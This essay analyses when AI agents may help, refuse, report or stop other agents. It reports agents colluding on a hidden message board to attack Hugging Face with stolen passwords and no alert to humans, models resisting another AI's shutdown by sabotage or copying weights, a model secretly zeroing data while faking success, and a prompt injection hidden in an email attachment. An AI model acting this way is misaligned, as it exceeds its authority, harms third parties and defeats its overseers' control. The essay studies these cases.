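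These limits are sensible because a defender usually cannot tell whose computer he would be attacking. The man in Riesa could see the drone over his garden, but one agent in the British tests sent its traffic through Tor, a network of volunteers' computers that disguises where traffic comes from. Anyone who struck at the apparent source would have hit a volunteer's computer. An agent may also be working from a machine it has taken over from an earlier victim. Like the bystander at the precipice, the owner of that machine is not liable to defensive harm.

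In an extreme case, breaking into the computer of the company hosting the agent could be the lesser evil. This might be so if the agent were switching off a hospital's ventilators, the company did not answer, and taking the hospital offline would also stop the ventilators. If the hospital's engineer breaks in, she should do no more damage than it takes to stop the agent, and should tell the company immediately. She would still be relying on a court to accept a defence of necessity afterwards.

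### Keeping it running, and doing what it asks

Suppose a night-shift operator at the security firm sees the agent move from the haulage company's network into another firm's servers. He knows nobody has authorised this, but he leaves it running because the client pays by results. He is more than a bystander because he controls the agent, and once he knowingly lets it continue, a court could treat him as breaking into the servers himself. He cannot be the agent's accessory, but a colleague who then knowingly gives the agent more computing power would be the operator's accessory.

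If nobody at the firm notices, nobody has committed an offence that requires intent, and the owner of the servers would have to sue the firm for negligence.

People who carry out an agent's requests can also go from innocent to guilty as they learn more. In the British tests, an agent sent messages to real people to persuade them to run malicious code. Someone who ran it in good faith would have been a victim, and at most an innocent agent in law. But someone who understood the code and ran it on his employer's computers would have committed the offence himself, and the agent's request would have given him no defence.

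Firms that supply servers, software or AI models are usually further from the harm. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the United States Supreme Court considered when a general service becomes liable for what its customers do. In 2017, a gunman killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub on behalf of Islamic State. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that makes a person liable for knowingly giving substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism. They argued that the companies knew Islamic State was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, and had done too little to remove the group.

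The court ruled unanimously for the companies. Justice Thomas asked whether they had consciously and culpably taken part in the attack so as to help it succeed. He took his framework from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a woman was held liable for a murder a burglar committed during a burglary because she had kept his accounts and typed his business letters, although she was not there. The companies had no such connection with the nightclub attack. Their systems recommended Islamic State's material in the same way as anyone else's, and failing to remove a customer did not make them liable without a separate duty to do so.

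Under this approach, the less help someone gives, the more he must know about the wrong to be liable. The court also did not rule out claims against suppliers who provide a routine service in an unusual way or sell especially dangerous goods.

A hosting company with a million customers is therefore not culpable just because one of them runs an agent that steals payroll records. Its position would be much worse if the haulage company sent it evidence identifying the account and the host then helped the customer get around the block. The developer of the model is more directly involved in the wrong than Twitter was, because the model itself breaks in rather than just carrying the attacker's messages. The developer plainly gives substantial help, but usually does not know about the particular attack.

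A supplier with legitimate customers can still face legal claims. Koenig (2026), in *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims*, reports that a federal judge in New York largely refused to dismiss Reddit's lawsuit against Oxylabs, a Lithuanian company that Reddit accuses of scraping data for Perplexity. The judge saw no reason to excuse Oxylabs just because it also offers its services for legitimate purposes. The decision lets the case continue but does not find Oxylabs liable.

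A hosting company that receives the haulage company's evidence can, if its terms allow, suspend the agent and ask the customer for the contract authorising the test. This would delay an honest security firm by an afternoon. The hosting company does not have to predict how a court would apply *Taamneh* before it acts.

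## May another AI system help, refuse, report or stop such an agent?

An accounting practice uses two AI agents. The correspondence agent reads and answers clients' emails, and the archive agent looks after the stored files. The correspondence agent asks the archive agent to delete a building firm's 2023 invoices "on the client's orders".

The message would look the same in three different situations. The building firm may have asked for the deletion, and the practice may be free to carry it out. The firm may have asked because tax inspectors want the invoices, in which case it cannot authorise anybody to destroy them. Or the firm may have asked for nothing, and somebody hid a line of text in an email attachment, which the correspondence agent read and mistook for an instruction.

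No court could convict the archive agent as an accessory, but its position is like that of the passer-by who hands over the iron bar, and we can ask what a person in the same job should do. "On the client's orders" is only a report that somebody gave permission, and the correspondence agent may sincerely believe it and still be wrong. Relaying an order adds no authority to it, however many agents pass it on.

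The archive agent should leave the files where they are and ask the practice's staff, using contact details it already has rather than any in the message. Waiting until morning would do almost no harm, but deletion may be permanent. If the correspondence agent had only asked it to clear out duplicate copies, it could have done so without checking, because an office can't get its work done if every agent demands proof for every request.

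Refusal is less effective when no agent can see the whole task. Suppose the correspondence agent asks one agent for a list of the invoices, asks another to switch off the overnight backup, and asks the archive agent to remove some "old files". None of these agents is an accessory, because an accessory must know what he is helping with, and they don't. Whoever hid the line in the attachment has used them all as instruments. The practice cannot fix this by telling each agent to refuse wrongful requests, because each request looks harmless on its own.

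### What happened in the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, many agents knew what they were joining. OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It gave each agent a target and a particular weakness to use, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents looking for another way to pass found that they could leave messages for each other on a shared internal system. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

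Most of the agents had worked out that nobody had authorised the attack. One wrote in its reasoning that the user "only authorizes target server", and METR found no case of an agent concluding that the attack was part of its task. These agents therefore had no putative justification, whereas Anthropic's Mythos 5 could at least claim that it thought the internet was simulated.

To find out why agents joined, the investigators had an AI model examine the reasoning of 100 that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

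| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about or reach the program that scored the tests | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the target software | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter of these agents appear to have been acting on an assignment. The assignments carried no authority, since no agent on the board had the right to send another into Hugging Face's systems. The agents did develop something that looked like authority, with owners for each project and the power to veto other agents' plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages, which could show which agent had sent an order but not that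 it was entitled to give it.

OpenAI puts more weight on how it had trained its models. It had taught them to work together through an official tool, and it thinks they began doing the same through improvised channels, which training then sometimes rewarded. Impossible tasks also contributed. In OpenAI's own tests, 22% of the tasks (198 of 898) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. One agent also cited its peers' behaviour as a reason to continue, in words that would be a confession from a human employee: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

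A few agents held back. One concluded that another agent was doing something malicious and stayed out of the attack. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen passwords. In a third case, an agent asked the board whether it could email a real person to ask for access to some data. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security. The agent that had asked obeyed, but METR thinks it probably took part in the attack anyway. Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined.

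METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found no agent that tried to alert a human. It found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so. Some agents thought that reporting was not their task, and some saw no way to report and did not look for one. Others raised their concerns with the attackers on the message board.

A serious weakness of these findings is that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part, to read the transcripts. They spent six days at OpenAI and could not read millions of words themselves. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR saw no sign that it lied but could not rule this out. The number of agents that objected is therefore uncertain, but only a handful were found, so the count would have to be very wrong for objections to have been common.

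A report to a human might not have been enough either. On 27 June, during an earlier test, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agent that refused to join in July did what the received rule requires of a potential accessory, but its refusal did not protect Hugging Face without somebody able and willing to act on a warning.

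### What the developers' rules require

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to set out how its Claude models should behave, covers messages like the one about the invoices. Claude should treat instructions from an agent it does not work for as information, not orders. If such an agent passes on an approval it had no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved. Claude should check approvals of harmful or irreversible actions against other available evidence.

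An AI agent can sometimes instruct other agents. When one copy of Claude divides a job among several others, they may take instructions from it much as they would from a human user. But an agent cannot pass on more authority than it was given. Even if the practice has put the correspondence agent in charge of the archive agent, the correspondence agent can direct only the work that the practice has entrusted to it.

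The constitution also forbids Claude to help other AIs, including copies of itself, to escape human control. Claude should report such behaviour to the people it works for even if they have not asked, and should not go along with a group of agents that is drifting into harm. Anthropic accepts that reporting severe human misconduct to outsiders, such as the police or a newspaper, could be right in principle. For now, though, it wants Claude to rule out doing so without authorisation, because Claude's judgement is not good enough and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. The constitution's absolute prohibitions limit Claude's own actions and do not oblige it to stop others.

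OpenAI's Model Spec serves the same purpose for OpenAI's models. Under the December 2025 edition, material that reaches a model through its tools has no authority by default, so the model doesn't have to follow instructions from another agent that arrive this way. The Model Spec also forbids models to adopt their own goals, for example by acting as an enforcer of law or morality through whistleblowing or vigilantism. A model therefore may not take it upon itself to police another agent, but it can still tell its own user that the agent has asked for something odd, since that is part of doing the user's work honestly.

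Both companies allow their models to refuse, and neither gives them general permission to intervene. They differ more in emphasis than in result, although only Anthropic's text plainly makes reporting other AIs part of a model's job.

Written rules help only if models follow them, and the instructions an agent gets at the start of a task appear to matter a lot. OpenAI ran its July tests with lighter instructions than its customers' agents receive. It later built a test of how often models break into systems outside their task, and found that its usual product instructions and software could reduce this more than a hundredfold. The company calls some of these experiments preliminary, and they tested whether an agent would itself misbehave, not whether it would report another agent.

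### Do models report wrongdoing or protect each other?

*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* comes closest to testing reporting. The researchers gave models tools and ordinary office tasks that exposed them to staged misconduct, then watched whether they reported it to an outside party, such as a regulator, without their user's knowledge. Reporting rates varied widely between model families. Models reported less often when their assigned task was more complex or when they had a detailed workflow and more tools, and more often when their instructions encouraged them to act morally.

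These results are a problem for anyone who wants to rely on AI witnesses, because whether a witness reports a fraud should depend on the fraud and the evidence, not on how busy the witness is. The models on OpenAI's message board would also have been busy with difficult tasks.

The same model can respond differently to the same facts. *Why did my model do that?* describes a test in which a model had to improve an email asking investors for money. While reading the company's files, it found that the main client used the product to watch and target a population. Sometimes it added a warning to the email, sometimes it refused to continue, and sometimes it polished the email and kept quiet. Refusal would have been safe in any of these runs. Adding the warning is harder to defend if the model sent it without telling the user, who had asked for help with an email, not for a disclosure.

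Other experiments have looked at what models do when humans want to shut down another AI. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models from six developers. Toback (2026), in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, describes one scenario in which a fictional company told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would have shut down another AI. Without being told to, all eight models sometimes protected the other system, for example by introducing deliberate errors, disabling the shutdown process or copying the other model's weights (the numbers that make it up) elsewhere.

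Under the received rule, these models resisted a justified act, because the company owned the server and was entitled to switch it off. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers suggest models may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or something like solidarity with them. That aversion might be admirable in other settings, but it would make a model poor at guarding against other models. The scenarios were artificial, however, and although they show that every one of these models can behave this way, they do not show how often any of them would in ordinary use.

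People are also known to be reluctant to report colleagues, so an AI system should not be compared with a perfect witness. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues start from earlier findings that people ask AI agents for profitable misconduct more readily than they ask humans, and that AI agents comply more readily. In their experiment, 600 people instructed a human or an AI agent on how far to put profit before accuracy when reporting dice rolls, possibly at a charity's expense. They conclude that a third party who can blow the whistle can contain the damage. This supports having a witness, but doesn't settle whether the witness should be another AI.

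### Should an AI system ever resist another?

The case for active resistance starts from the received rule, under which anyone may stop an unjustified act. The passer-by with the iron bar needed no official authority to defend the woman. If the archive agent sees the correspondence agent destroying records without permission, it seems arbitrary that a human clerk may unplug that agent and the archive agent may not. The archive agent does not need rights of its own, because it would be defending the client's rights.

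An AI system may also be the only witness. *AIs as Whistleblowers* notes that AI monitors can read the logs of other AI systems. OpenAI's agents took under 13 hours to get from their first foothold in Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access in several parts of them. Hundreds of agents were watching throughout, but OpenAI's staff did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after the attack had ended.

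But AI witnesses are bad at judging whether another agent is authorised to act. An agent that saw the security firm's software copying payroll records could not tell whether the haulage company had ordered a test. Even the agents on the message board misread each other. One found that somebody had changed its files, concluded that the culprit was "reckless or malign", and decided to change them back. If two agents each think the other is an attacker, they are in the same position as Dan and Allan, except that people may not have time to intervene.

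Deception makes this worse. If an agent will shut down any system it believes to be harmful, someone who can send it false evidence can use it to shut down a harmless one. The person who hid a line in the attachment could change that line to say that the archive agent was causing harm, and so get the correspondence agent to shut it down.

The strongest objection to letting an AI system stop such an agent comes from the number of copies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that copies of one model monitor 100,000 tasks a day, of which ten are harmful. The model spots nine of the ten and mistakes one legitimate task in a thousand for a harmful one. If it stops every task it flags, it will stop nine harmful tasks and about 100 legitimate ones, so more than nine in ten of its interventions will be mistakes. If it only reports them, the same mistakes will just give a human extra reports to read.

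The result depends on how common wrongdoing is. Most agents on the message board were attacking Hugging Face, so an agent that had read it for an hour would rarely have been wrong to think that another agent there was taking part. The objection therefore shows that a general policy of intervening would be dangerous even for a model that is usually right, but not that an AI system can never know enough to intervene. Human passers-by also make mistakes, but many copies of a model can make the same mistake at once.

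The argument from limited roles should rest on the means an AI system uses, rather than on its assigned job. An archive agent's job is to look after files, but the passer-by's job was not to stop robberies either. He used his own hands, whereas an AI system can act only through computers, accounts and passwords that other people have lent it for a purpose. Often it can stop another agent only by using them for something else. It then needs a better reason than it would need to report the agent, just as a clerk who borrows a master key to lock a suspected thief in his office needs a better reason than one who shouts for help.

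Covert resistance is worse still, because nobody can check it. Anthropic found transcripts of models that objected to an experiment at an AI laboratory and secretly changed the work instead of refusing it. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced data the experiment depended on with zeros, let the run appear to succeed, and admitted this only when asked directly. Several other models also intervened without permission but disclosed it. Even if Gemini's objection had been sound, the researchers would have learned nothing from it, whereas an open refusal lets others decide whether the objector is right.

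Someone also has to answer for a mistaken intervention. A rescuer who injures an innocent man can end up in court, as Young did, but an AI system cannot. Even wrongful reports raise this problem, and *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) notes that the law has yet to settle who is liable for them. The paper also suggests that an AI reporting on other agents would be an auditor rather than a whistleblower. This comparison is helpful because an auditor has been given access, knows whom to tell, and has no power to arrest anyone.

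### When no human can answer in time

These objections support a middle position, in which an AI system should refuse to help with harm and report it to the people it works for, but intervene only in ways that someone has already authorized. This position is difficult to apply when those people are asleep and can't respond to the report.

At three in the morning, the correspondence agent starts deleting every client's records, including the backups. It will finish in four minutes. The archive agent sends an urgent message to the staff, but nobody replies.

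If the deletions have to pass through the archive agent, it can save the records by refusing to delete them. The software maintainer who rejected malicious code in the British tests did much the same. If the correspondence agent can delete the files directly, the result depends on what the practice arranged beforehand. If the practice has told the archive agent to freeze the archive whenever somebody deletes more than a hundred files in a minute, the agent should do so at once, even if it cannot tell whether the deletions are authorised, because the staff can lift the freeze in the morning.

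OpenAI is building arrangements in which humans decide in advance who may stop what. One of its models can review another agent's riskier actions and block them before they happen. When its monitors detect something serious, they page staff at any hour, and staff who cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm are expected to pause the work. The company is also developing a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. Thirty minutes would be far too slow for the accounting practice, so an automatic freeze matters more there than paging staff.

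The hard case is one where the practice has made no arrangements, so the archive agent has no power to freeze anything. While searching for a way to help, it finds an administrator's password in an old file. Under the middle position it may not use the password, and the records are lost, which harms clients who did nothing wrong. The rule is probably still right, because if a model will use a stray password whenever it is sure that disaster is minutes away, anyone able to stage a disaster can get it to use one. Many agents on OpenAI's message board also used passwords they found for reasons that seemed good to them.

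Now suppose the correspondence agent works for a hospital and is deleting the doses for patients on overnight drips. If the archive agent used the password to suspend it for ten minutes, changed nothing else and kept calling the ward, it is hard to believe that the archive agent would have done wrong. If any act could have a lesser-evil justification, this one would. A developer might still be right not to train models to look for such exceptions, because across many copies false emergencies could outnumber real ones. The rule would then forbid a justified act in this case, and the patients would suffer as a result. The hospital can prevent this by giving the archive agent, in advance, a narrow power to suspend changes to the drug records and wake a nurse.
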